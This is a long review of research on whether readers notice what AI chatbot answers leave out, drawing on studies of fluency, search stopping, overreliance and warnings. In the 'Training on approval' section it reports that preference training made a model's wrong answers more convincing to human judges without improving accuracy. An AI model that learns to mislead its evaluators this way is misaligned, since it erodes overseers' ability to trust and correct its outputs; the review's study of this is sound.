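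This study is close to a test with planted omissions, because the researchers controlled both what was left out and whether the children knew enough to notice. But the children had just learned the missing facts and the researchers asked them for a rating. The result therefore shows that they could recognise a gap under good conditions, not how often they would notice one without being asked.

Adults with relevant knowledge also seem to be less affected by omissions. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues describe an experiment from 1992 in which people judged a camera from either a few or many favourable facts. People with low or moderate knowledge of cameras liked it about as much and felt as sure of their opinion with a few facts as with many. Experts were less likely to form an extreme opinion from a few facts.

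Their bicycle experiment provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Students who did badly on a test of bicycle knowledge named an average of 2.31 features they had read about and 1.00 that they had not. For those who did best, the figures were 2.22 and 1.78, and the difference was not significant. But this top group had only 18 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Łajewska and colleagues' study of one-sided chatbot answers, which was also small, found no significant benefit from familiarity either.

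Knowledge helps only if the reader thinks to use it. Fischhoff and colleagues also gave the shortened fault tree to car mechanics, who knew that cars have ignition systems. The mechanics increased their estimate for "all other problems" by only about half as much as they should have.

The "Moses illusion", which Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson described in 1981, is a more familiar example. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. They rarely make this mistake if the question names someone less like Noah, such as Nixon. People miss this commission error even though the wrong name in the question could jog their memory. An omission provides no such cue. A pharmacist who could explain the three-drug combination might still not think of it while reading a fluent paragraph about ibuprofen doses.

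Using knowledge while reading takes a lot of work. In the 1979 study of contradictory texts mentioned earlier, Markman had some children repeat the conflicting sentences aloud and warned others that the text contained a problem. She concluded that to notice a contradiction, a reader has to store the information, draw the right inferences, hold them in mind together and compare them. A reader looking for an omission must also supply one side of the comparison from memory.

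In an experiment published in 1977, Ellen Markman gave children in the first three grades instructions for a card game. The instructions told them to see who had the "special card" but never explained what made a card special. The younger children often thought they understood, and realised something was missing only when they tried to play. Older children tended to notice sooner. Playing exposed the gap because the children reached a point where they didn't know what to do. With many AI answers, following the advice doesn't expose what was left out. A reader can follow the ibuprofen reply exactly without getting stuck.

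Adults also overestimate how well they understand things. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. The participants then wrote out step by step how each device worked and rated themselves again, and their ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil call this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. They found it was stronger for how things work than for simple facts, such as the names of capital cities. The experiment tested people's own understanding, so it is only indirect evidence about whether they notice gaps in a text. But someone who feels they already understand how a painkiller works has little reason to wonder what an explanation of it has left out.

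### The cost of looking for gaps

It can be reasonable not to look for missing information, because a reader who investigated every fact missing from an answer would never decide anything. Some theories of how people respond to risks assume that people stop searching before that point. *The More Insufficient, the More Avoidance* describes the "sufficiency principle", according to which people put in as much effort as they need to feel they know enough to choose. They search further when they know less than they think they need to.

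It can make sense to stop looking for omissions. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reader can think of 20 things an answer might have left out. Each takes five minutes to check and has an independent 1% chance of being an important omission. Checking all 20 would take an hour and 40 minutes and would have about an 18% chance of finding at least one important omission. Few people would check that much before choosing a film, though they might before an operation.

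Checking is more worthwhile if the reader knows where to look. If one possible gap, such as an interaction with another medicine, has a 10% chance of being an important omission, five minutes spent checking it has a 10% chance of finding a problem, compared with 18% for the hour and 40 minutes of checking in the first case. A pharmacist would know to check interactions first, but a patient who doesn't may decide that searching further isn't worthwhile.

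On this view, the people who read about the school behaved sensibly. They had no sign that arguments were missing, and they had little reason to look for more because the decision was hypothetical. The argument is less convincing for the students who read the legal cases. They knew that the other side had arguments and could have predicted them from the page in front of them. Briefly considering how strong those arguments were likely to be would have removed much of the bias, but most of the students don't appear to have done so.

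## Do fluent, long or confident answers make readers less likely to notice gaps?

Readers can't check an answer for every possible gap, so they have to decide when to stop. One proposal is that they stop when an answer is easy to read, because they feel they have understood it and take that feeling as a sign that it is true or tells them enough. If this is right, AI answers pose a particular problem, because a chatbot's reply is usually grammatical and well organised whether or not it is complete.

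Any of these steps could fail. A reader may find an answer easy to read but still doubt it, or believe it and still look for more. Researchers have mostly tested the steps separately and have usually measured belief, trust or confidence, not whether anyone noticed an omission.

### Ease and truth

*Processing fluency* is how easy something feels to read or understand. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are more likely to believe a statement they have encountered before, and a common explanation is that repetition makes it easier to process. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz reported a similar result without repetition. They showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that either stood out from the background or blended into it. People judged the easily visible statements true slightly more often.

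These experiments support the claim that people more readily believe what is easy to process. But every sentence in the ibuprofen reply is accurate, so a reader who believed it because of its smooth wording would still believe something true. The harm comes if the reader also concludes that the reply contains enough information, which the experiments on truth didn't test.

### The feeling of having thought enough

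In *The Seductions of Clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2021) offers an account of how people reach that conclusion. Nobody can fully investigate every everyday question, so people deciding how to vote or spend their money need a quick way to estimate whether they have thought enough. Nguyen proposes that they rely partly on a sense of clarity, the feeling that goes with understanding. They keep investigating while they feel confused and move on once things feel clear.

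People can feel that they understand a subject when they don't. Those who do understand it can sort its parts, see how they connect, explain new cases and pass the explanation on. Nguyen argues that some systems of thought give people an exaggerated sense that they can do these things, so they stop inquiring before they find the flaws. His examples include conspiracy theories, which seem to explain every event, and numerical scores, such as the index that ranks countries by quality of life. He adds that nobody has to intend this effect, since an institution may adopt a score just to manage a large amount of data.

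The ibuprofen reply could work the same way. It answers a worry about safety with a number of tablets, an interval between doses and a daily limit. A reader who knows exactly what to do may feel the question is settled.

Another philosopher, J.D. Trout, argues that scientists should largely ignore the feeling of understanding and judge an explanation by its predictions. Nguyen replies that this may suit a long scientific project but not people with limited time, who need a rough signal of when to stop. On his account, people who stop too early are often using a reasonable shortcut and aren't necessarily lazy.

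Nguyen argues that the idea would explain findings from psychology, sociology and history. He acknowledges that this can only make it a plausible hypothesis, and he did not test it experimentally. He also distinguishes clarity from ease of reading. Someone can read a paragraph effortlessly and still not know what to do, so even if clarity does end inquiry, fluent wording may not produce clarity.

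### Does harder reading restart checking?

If ease of reading stops people from thinking, making a text harder to read might get them to think again. Adam Alter, Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues reported such an effect in 2007. They gave 40 Princeton students three puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

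Students given the puzzles in a hard-to-read font solved 2.45 on average, while those given a normal font solved 1.90. Alter and colleagues suggested that the students with the hard-to-read font mistook the effort of reading for a sign that the puzzles were difficult, and so thought harder.

*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it. Across 7,367 participants, the average was 1.42 puzzles solved with the hard-to-read font and 1.43 with the normal one. The 95% interval for the effect ran from 0.06 fewer puzzles solved to 0.05 more, so a useful benefit is unlikely. Only the original experiment found a significant improvement.

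The original result came almost entirely from one puzzle, about machines making widgets. Sixteen of the 20 students with the difficult font solved it, compared with four of the 20 with the normal font. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it. Meyer and colleagues calculate that if half the normal-font group had also solved it, the original result would not have been significant. They conclude that the normal-font group probably did badly by chance.

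In two of the experiments, the researchers told participants afterwards that the tempting answers were wrong and let them try again. With this hint, 2,145 people solved all three puzzles. Before the hint, those of them given the difficult font had averaged 2.45 correct answers and those given the normal font 2.46, so the difficult font had not prompted them to use an ability they already had.

The evidence on error detection is weaker. Hyunjin Song and Norbert Schwarz reported in 2008 that a hard-to-read font helped people avoid the Moses illusion, in which people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark fail to notice that it should be Noah. Meyer and Frederick could not replicate this. They did replicate another reported effect, on football bets, but it was tiny and disappeared when they reworded the question.

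Hard-to-read fonts slow people down a little. In the four experiments that timed participants, they took about 53 seconds over the puzzles in a hard-to-read font and 50 in a normal one. They may have spent the extra time making out the letters. Meyer and colleagues thought that such fonts might still help memory, but *Disfluent Difficulties Are Not Desirable Difficulties* reports no such benefit from Sans Forgetica, one such font.

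These results count against the idea that people think more carefully whenever a text is harder to read, but smooth prose could still make them less careful. An awkward font has nothing to do with what a text says, and readers may put up with it. An AI answer's fluency comes from its wording and organisation, which readers could more easily mistake for signs of knowledge.

### Longer explanations and surer wording

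In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested two of these features in AI text. They showed 179 people in the United States a model's answers to exam or trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

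Each answer could appear in nine forms, which combined one of three levels of expressed confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) with a long explanation, a short one or none. Long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. Each person saw only one form of a given question, and similar numbers of people saw each form.

Steyvers and colleagues found that surer wording strongly increased readers' confidence in an answer. Short explanations also increased it, and long ones increased it further. But the longer explanations didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this as the chance that a reader rates a right answer higher than a wrong one, with 0.5 meaning pure guesswork. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and their analysis favoured the conclusion that there was no real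 difference.

Readers may have been responding to the reasons in a longer explanation rather than to its length. Longer explanations usually give more reasons, and it can be sensible to trust a claim more when someone gives reasons for it. In this experiment, though, the researchers varied the explanation after the model had chosen its answer, so a longer explanation didn't make the answer more likely to be correct. Most participants couldn't judge the reasons for themselves. On the multiple-choice questions, including those in a companion experiment, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

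Steyvers and colleagues also looked at what would happen if an answer's wording matched the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. They did this by keeping only the ratings for answers where the wording and internal confidence already matched. Readers' confidence then followed the model's accuracy more closely, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate.

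Even wording that matches the model's confidence might not help readers notice omissions. An answer could say with justified confidence that most adults can take ibuprofen and still leave out the kidney risk. Each question in this experiment had a single correct answer, so readers judged whether the answer was right and had no reason to consider whether it was complete.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether an assertive tone hides false statements. They instructed several models to write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides either cautiously or with authority. Online workers who had not seen these instructions marked errors in the texts, and the researchers checked a subset themselves.

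| Tone the models were told to use | Workers marked a factual error | Researchers marked a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of texts | 12.5% of texts |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers marked the fewest errors in the assertive texts, where the researchers marked the most, even though the workers had been instructed to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers' percentages appear to rest on only about 50 to 60 texts per tone, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain. Some of the errors the workers marked may not have been errors, so their percentages don't measure how many real errors they caught.

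The instruction also affected the content as well as the tone. Hosking and colleagues noticed that the cautious texts tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims that could be wrong. Such texts may contain fewer errors but more omissions. If researchers used the same method to study gaps, the cautious answers could therefore be less complete, and the researchers couldn't tell whether readers were responding to the tone or to the missing content.

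Hosking and colleagues asked about ten kinds of error, but omission was not one of them. They based some of their categories on the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for conversation, one of which is that speakers should give as much information as is required and no more. They used this rule to justify a category for repetition, and to interpret their finding that people preferred longer texts until repetition became a problem, but they did not add a category for texts that say too little. They also found that texts that people rated as more assertive tended to get higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Training models on such ratings may make the models sound more certain without making them more complete. The researchers call their evidence on this preliminary.

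### Explanations and links

The later steps of the proposed chain concern what readers do next. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) preregistered an experiment and ran it in August 2024 with 308 people in the United States. They gave participants difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer appeared alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both.

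The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta and how often they said they would be likely to ask a follow-up question.

| What Theta gave | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Likely to follow up when Theta was right | Likely to follow up when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 71% | 65% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 28% | 28% |
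| Sources | 73% | 68% | 34% | 47% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 13% | 26% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the researchers chose questions that most people in an earlier trial had got wrong. But explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, whereas sources raised it for right answers and lowered it for wrong ones.

This experiment's closest measure of noticing gaps is whether participants said they would ask follow-up questions. When Theta gave only a one-sentence answer, participants said they would probably ask more in about two-thirds or more of the responses. One wrote that such answers "felt incomplete". People also noticed when links were missing, and 29 wrote that they had overruled Theta for that reason. A fact missing from a well-written explanation is much harder to spot than missing reasons or sources, which anyone can see.

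Once Theta gave an explanation, far fewer people expected to follow up, and the figure was 28% whether Theta was right or wrong. The explanations therefore seem to have satisfied people regardless of their quality, though some drop may be reasonable, because an explanation could have answered the question they would have asked.

Participants' behavior gives less support to the idea that explanations stop people from checking. When sources were available, participants opened at least one for 25% of the right answers with an explanation and 28% of those without. For wrong answers, the figures were 22% and 28%. The effect of the explanation was not statistically significant. Clicking had little room to fall, because 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. Still, reported follow-up questions dropped sharply without a comparable drop in the only form of checking the researchers could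 observe.

Some explanations contradicted themselves. When asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants agreed with 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction like this, compared with 83% when it was consistent.

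Kim and colleagues found these contradictions in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers rather than creating them, so something else about those three questions may have caused part of the difference. The result suggests that a visible flaw can make people less accepting of a fluent text, though most still accepted it. An omission leaves no conflicting figures for readers to notice.

Links can also make an answer more credible without anyone opening them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, and others saw one or five. For some of those who saw citations, the researchers replaced the links with random ones from other people's questions.

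People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. The researchers report in their abstract that even random citations raised trust, although less than relevant ones did. Answers with random citations that people checked averaged 7.55 for trust, which was not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations.

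People checked citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, and Ding and colleagues counted moving the mouse over a link as a check. People gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked. But they chose which citations to check and may have picked those they already doubted, so this doesn't show that checking reduced trust. The researchers expected checking to be a sign of low trust.

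The researchers cut the chatbot's longer answers to three sentences, so some participants probably read answers that lacked something the full version had included. Answers without citations still got an average rating of 7.73 out of 10. But the researchers did not ask whether anything seemed to be missing, and many three-sentence answers may have been adequate, so the rating doesn't show how many gaps people overlooked.

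In a much smaller experiment, reported in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park, 2025), six people answered quiz questions with a chatbot's help. They opened the source 70% of the time when the answer began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the time when it didn't. Six people are too few to show how common this response is. If it does hold more widely, confident wording could discourage checking simply by leaving out the expression of doubt that prompts it.

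### An experiment on fluency and omissions

None of these experiments varied how polished an answer was and then measured whether readers noticed an omission. The simplest design that would do this uses four versions of each answer: complete and polished, complete and plain, incomplete and polished, and incomplete and plain.

As in the test described earlier, the complete ibuprofen answers would have a sentence about kidneys where the incomplete ones have a sentence about storage. The plain versions would give the same facts in the same order as the polished ones, in correct but slightly clumsy sentences. A separate group of readers could confirm that the polished versions are easier to read, and another could check that the rewriting hasn't added or removed any facts, a problem that Hosking and colleagues' cautious texts would create.

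Readers would first decide whether to take the tablet, and could ask questions or search. If fluency makes readers less likely to notice gaps unprompted, those who read the polished incomplete answer should ask about kidneys or drug interactions less often than those who read the plain incomplete one. After readers decide, researchers could ask all of them whether anything important was missing.

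To work out what polish does, a study needs complete answers as well as incomplete ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that readers flag 40% of plain incomplete answers and 20% of plain complete ones. If polish lowered these figures to 23% and 9%, readers would be less willing to flag anything, but their sensitivity (d′) would still be about 0.6. If it changed them to 33% and 26%, d′ would fall to about 0.2, meaning readers were worse at telling the two kinds of answer apart. A general warning might make readers more willing to flag answers, but it would do little to help them tell incomplete answers from complete ones.

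A study would need roughly 1,500 readers to detect a fall in d′ from 0.6 to 0.2 if each reader judged one answer. It would also need many different questions, since polished writing might hide one omission and make another more obvious.

Researchers should test the effects of length and confidence separately. They could vary length by adding true but unimportant sentences, and confidence by changing only the phrases that express certainty.

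Some readers must also know enough to notice the gap. If everyone missed it in both the polished and the plain version, the experiment would find no effect of polish, even if polish does hide gaps from more knowledgeable readers. Researchers could recruit pharmacists as well as patients, or teach some participants the relevant fact beforehand, along with several others, much as Gweon and colleagues let children explore a toy first.

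## Why do readers stop looking once an answer satisfies them?

Looking for what an AI answer leaves out is a kind of search, and the reader has to decide when to stop. A reader who is satisfied with the answer may stop too early. Psychologists have mostly studied this decision with pictures, because they can control exactly what there is to find. Two of their results suggest why readers might stop too early, although applying either to text is an inference.

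### Finding one thing and missing the next

Radiologists who find one abnormality in a scan become more likely to miss a second. This is called "satisfaction of search", after a 1960s theory that radiologists stop looking because the first find satisfies them. Such misses can account for up to a third of certain kinds of error in reading scans, according to *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021).

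The theory has had mixed support. In an early test, radiologists spent as long on X-rays with two abnormalities as on those with one, and *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* rejected the idea that they stop early. One rival explanation is that the first find makes people look for more of the same. Another is that it uses up attention and memory they need to find the second.

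Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, found new evidence for the original theory. They asked 60 people with no radiology training to find semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and jungles. Each scene had up to two faces, some easy to see and some hard. Participants found 58% of the hard faces that were alone in a scene, but 48% of the same faces when the scene also contained an easy one. When they missed the hard face, they had searched for an average of 12.8 seconds if they had found the easy one and 16.5 seconds if the hard face was alone.

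People who searched longer after an easy find tended to lose less accuracy on the hard faces, though the correlation was modest (−0.32). In a smaller test, 18 radiologists showed a similar drop in accuracy, from 68.5% to 50%.

In this experiment, it was partly reasonable to stop sooner after finding a face. A hard face appeared in a third of the scenes with an easy face and in half of the scenes without an easy face, so a person who had found nothing had better reason to keep looking. The researchers didn't tell participants these proportions, but some participants may have sensed them.

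If the picture experiments apply to readers, noticing one gap in an answer should make them less likely to notice another. Someone might see that the ibuprofen reply doesn't mention stomach bleeding, look that up, and never wonder about their kidneys. Finding the answer itself might also make readers stop looking, as when someone who wanted to know the dose finds it. The picture experiments support this second prediction less, because the first and second things people found in them were the same kind of thing, while an answer and a gap are not.

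Searching a text for a gap also differs from searching a picture for a hidden face, because the face is on the screen for anyone who keeps looking, while a kidney warning that the AI left out isn't in the reply.

### When gaps are rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a tool in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In a screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

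Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The rarity of targets had no reliable effect on how well people could tell images with a target from images without one (sensitivity, d′). It had a large effect on response bias (c), with people needing more evidence before they reported a rare target. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in bias, so the average shift may be too high.

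If readers behave the same way, people who mostly see complete answers will need to feel more strongly that something is missing before they act on it. Reader A in the earlier table of invented readers would become like reader C, who has the same ability but rarely flags anything.

The size of the shift would depend on how rare gaps are. In most of the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, targets appeared in 2 to 5% of the low-prevalence trials. The doctors at Davis reported a gap in 18% of their AI-drafted notes, well above that range. But they gave omissions one of the two highest harm ratings in only seven of 356 notes, or 2%, so serious gaps may be rare enough for the effect to matter.

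The shift was larger when researchers told people after every trial whether they had been right, so it may be smaller for chatbot users, who rarely find out whether an answer was complete. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and widen a category as its members become rarer. A reader who rarely finds a serious gap might then start to count trivial omissions as gaps.

Researchers also disagree about whether the misses come from stopping early. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many of them to haste and reports that people could catch such mistakes when they could correct their last response. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as hard to reduce and notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners show it too. In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low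 prevalence effect*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) studied people who watched a moving display continuously. They argue that a lower quitting threshold can't explain the effect in such tasks because there was no separate image to give up on.

The evidence is clearer that people learn when to give up from how quickly they usually succeed. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, researchers controlled when a target appeared by adding it to the display partway through the search. When targets appeared early, people spent about 25% less time searching displays that had none. People who usually get what they want from a chatbot at once might similarly learn to stop looking sooner, even when they should continue.

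### Silence as reassurance

A reader may also stop looking because they take an answer's failure to mention a problem as evidence that there isn't one. *MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026) proposes the term "AI omission trust" for a doctor's tendency to treat the absence of an AI alert as evidence that the patient is safe, without allowing for how often the system misses things. For example, staff might recheck a patient's vital signs less often after a sepsis prediction system gives a low-risk score.

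Karraz and Shahin say researchers have yet to test this concept. The small mammogram experiment described earlier fits it, since specialists caught far fewer cancers when working with a tool that had missed them. But the experiment doesn't show what the specialists inferred from the missing alert.

When a system reliably mentions problems, its silence is good evidence that there are none. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 20% chance that a painkiller interacts dangerously with a reader's tablets, and that a chatbot never warns of an interaction that doesn't exist. If it mentions 95% of real interactions, its silence cuts the chance of one to about 1%. If it mentions only half of them, the chance is still 11%. The reply would look the same in both cases, and most readers don't know which kind of chatbot they are using.

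One remedy for overreliance is to make doctors record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Karraz and Shahin argue that this can't help when the AI raises no alert, because nothing then prompts doctors to record a judgement. That seems too strong, since a hospital could require an independent judgement for every patient, though this would take more time.

### Saying "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) provides the most direct evidence involving AI on when people decide they know enough. In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six hard questions about details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it got these questions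 wrong almost every time.

In the first experiment, participants without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those with it declined 6%. In a repeat that used wrong answers recorded from the model, the figures were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also tested payment. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

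| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (advice shown automatically) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 (advice shown automatically) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

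The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. These figures come from different parts of the research. The first is from the repeat of experiment 1 alone, the second combines unpaid groups from several experiments, and the third is from the unpaid groups in experiment 2.

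Payment made people with the AI decline more often in experiments 3 and 4, by about six percentage points, but made no clear difference in experiment 2. Even when paid, they declined far less often than people without the AI. In all three experiments, they gave about 1.5 to 2 times as many correct answers when money was at stake. In experiments 2 and 3, where they could choose whether to see the advice, they asked for it less often when paid. They still did much worse than people without the AI. If the percentages in the table cover all six questions, the average paid participant in experiment 3 lost about 36 cents with the AI and 3 cents without it.

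Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable, but participants had little way of knowing that. When a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, answering is worthwhile whenever the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. Three newer models that the researchers checked all failed the hardest question but were often right on the others, so people used to such models had some reason to expect good advice.

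The experiments therefore show what people do with bad advice they have little reason to distrust. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested advice that is usually correct, which is the more relevant case for omissions. The AI's answers were also wrong rather than incomplete, and declining to answer is different from noticing a gap. Still, if merely seeing an answer makes people feel they know enough, it could also stop the thinking or searching that would have revealed an omission.

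### Searching less and learning less

Other researchers have compared AI answers with web search, in which people choose and combine sources themselves. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants (Digital Scholarship, *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, 2025). According to Price (2025), in *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article*, they randomly assigned people to use either a language model or web links to learn about topics such as planting a vegetable garden or coping with financial scams. The participants then wrote advice for others.

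People who had used the chatbot reported shallower knowledge. Their advice was sparser and less original, and other people were less likely to adopt it. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* reports that this was true even when both groups received the same facts, and when the chatbot's answers included web links.

The facts were the same in those tests, so omissions from the AI's answers can't explain the difference. Melumad and Yun attribute it to the work of finding and combining sources, which people reading a summary don't have to do. They did not measure whether anyone noticed a gap. But sparser advice may leave out more, so one person's shallow reading could lead to omissions in what the next person reads. People who learn less about a subject also have less knowledge to help them notice gaps in later answers.

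*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti et al., 2025) measured search effort more directly. Participants researched and compared products using either an AI search tool or a traditional search engine. Those with the AI tool finished faster, made fewer but more complex queries, and were more satisfied. Their decisions were about as accurate as those of people using traditional search when the tool's information was correct, but when it was wrong they relied on it too much and their decisions suffered. The errors were again false information, so the experiment doesn't show how people would cope if the tool left out a product feature.

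AI doesn't always make people explore less. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier findings that are consistent with people exploring more when they use language models, while shifting their attention to different parts of the web. An easy first answer may free time for a second question, but this helps with omissions only if the second question is about what the first answer left out.

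*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of how they had used it. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own abilities reported more.

Self-reports are particularly weak evidence about omissions because people can't report overlooking a fact that never crossed their minds. Someone who checked every sentence in the ibuprofen reply could honestly report a lot of critical thinking and still not know about the kidney risk. The survey also can't show that confidence in the AI caused people to think less, since they may have trusted it most on easy tasks that needed little thought.

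### Training on approval

What satisfies readers can affect the answers they get later, because developers commonly train chatbots partly on people's preferences. People compare or rate answers, and developers train a second model to predict those judgements. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If raters don't notice omissions, this process may reward answers that only seem complete. In the experiment on one-sided answers, readers' satisfaction was closely related to how balanced they thought an answer was.

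Raters who miss a gap lead training to favour incomplete answers only if they also prefer those answers for another reason, perhaps because they are more reassuring. Suppose that raters compare two answers about ibuprofen, only one of which includes the kidney warning. Those who notice the gap choose the complete answer. If the others choose at random, the complete answer still wins overall, and training favours it. But if 60% of the others prefer the incomplete answer, more than one rater in six must notice the gap for the complete answer to win. These figures are invented, but the physicians described earlier, who were reviewing draft replies to patients, corrected the ketoacidosis omission only a quarter of the time.

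Wen and colleagues (2024) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make a model's errors harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, people had a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers to programming problems and to questions about long passages were correct. They judged answers the model gave before and after this training. Training did not make the model better at the tasks, but the share of its wrong answers that people judged correct rose by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs.

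Those were wrong answers, and the raters had little time. Raters could reward an omission by accident even more easily, because they could check every sentence and find nothing false. But training on preferences could also reduce omissions. The raters studied by Hosking and colleagues preferred longer texts until repetition became a problem, and longer answers have room for more facts. Developers can also score answers against expert lists of what they should contain, such as those in HealthBench, so that the reward for including a fact doesn't depend on a reader noticing its absence.

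### When it makes sense to stop

A reader who becomes less willing to flag answers when gaps are rare isn't necessarily making a mistake. Signal detection theory gives a formula for the best threshold, which depends on how common gaps are and on how much each kind of error costs:

best c = ln[(complete answers ÷ incomplete answers) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed gap)] ÷ d′

If one answer in ten has an important gap, the best threshold c for a reader with the same sensitivity as readers A, B and C (d′ = 0.51) depends on how bad a missed gap is compared with a needless check. If they are equally bad, the best c is about 4.3, and the reader should almost never flag anything. If a missed gap is nine times as bad, the best c is 0, which is reader A's threshold. If it is 20 times as bad, the reader should flag about 97% of incomplete answers and 90% of complete ones.

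Because sensitivity is so low, readers' sense that something is missing does little to help them choose which answers to check. It makes more sense to choose by what is at stake. Someone looking up the colour of a football shirt in a film can stop at the first plausible answer, but a person who takes a diuretic and an ACE inhibitor should ask a pharmacist about ibuprofen even if the chatbot's reply seems complete.

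## Can readers be prompted or trained to notice more?

Not everyone will check an AI answer with a pharmacist, so it would help if readers could get better at noticing omissions themselves. Researchers have tried remedies from a one-line warning to hours of teaching, but they mostly measured whether readers spotted false statements or changed their confidence or choices, not whether they noticed omissions. A useful remedy would raise readers' sensitivity (d′) rather than only make them more suspicious.

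### General warnings

The remedy that requires the least effort from readers is a notice that answers may be wrong. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had 419 people in the United States rate the accuracy of 18 answers from GPT-3.5, a model long since surpassed, on a scale from 1 to 5. Six answers were accurate, six contained subtle fabrications and six contained glaring ones. One subtly false answer claimed that the sun looks pale violet from space, and its glaring counterpart claimed that the sun is neon green and that space agencies keep this secret. With every answer, about half of the participants saw a warning that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts.

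The warning lowered the average rating of subtly false answers from 3.29 to 3.13, and of glaringly false ones from 2.56 to 2.30. Ratings of accurate answers stayed at about 4.0. General suspicion would have lowered all three, so the warning seems to have made people slightly better at telling true answers from false ones, though it accounted for only 1 to 2% of the variation in the ratings of false answers.

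People who saw the warning detected 32% of the subtle inventions and 57% of the glaring ones, compared with 25% and 48% without it. Nahar and colleagues don't give separate false-alarm rates for the two groups, but ratings of accurate answers stayed steady, which suggests the rates were equal. If they were, d′ rose by about 0.2 for both kinds of invention.

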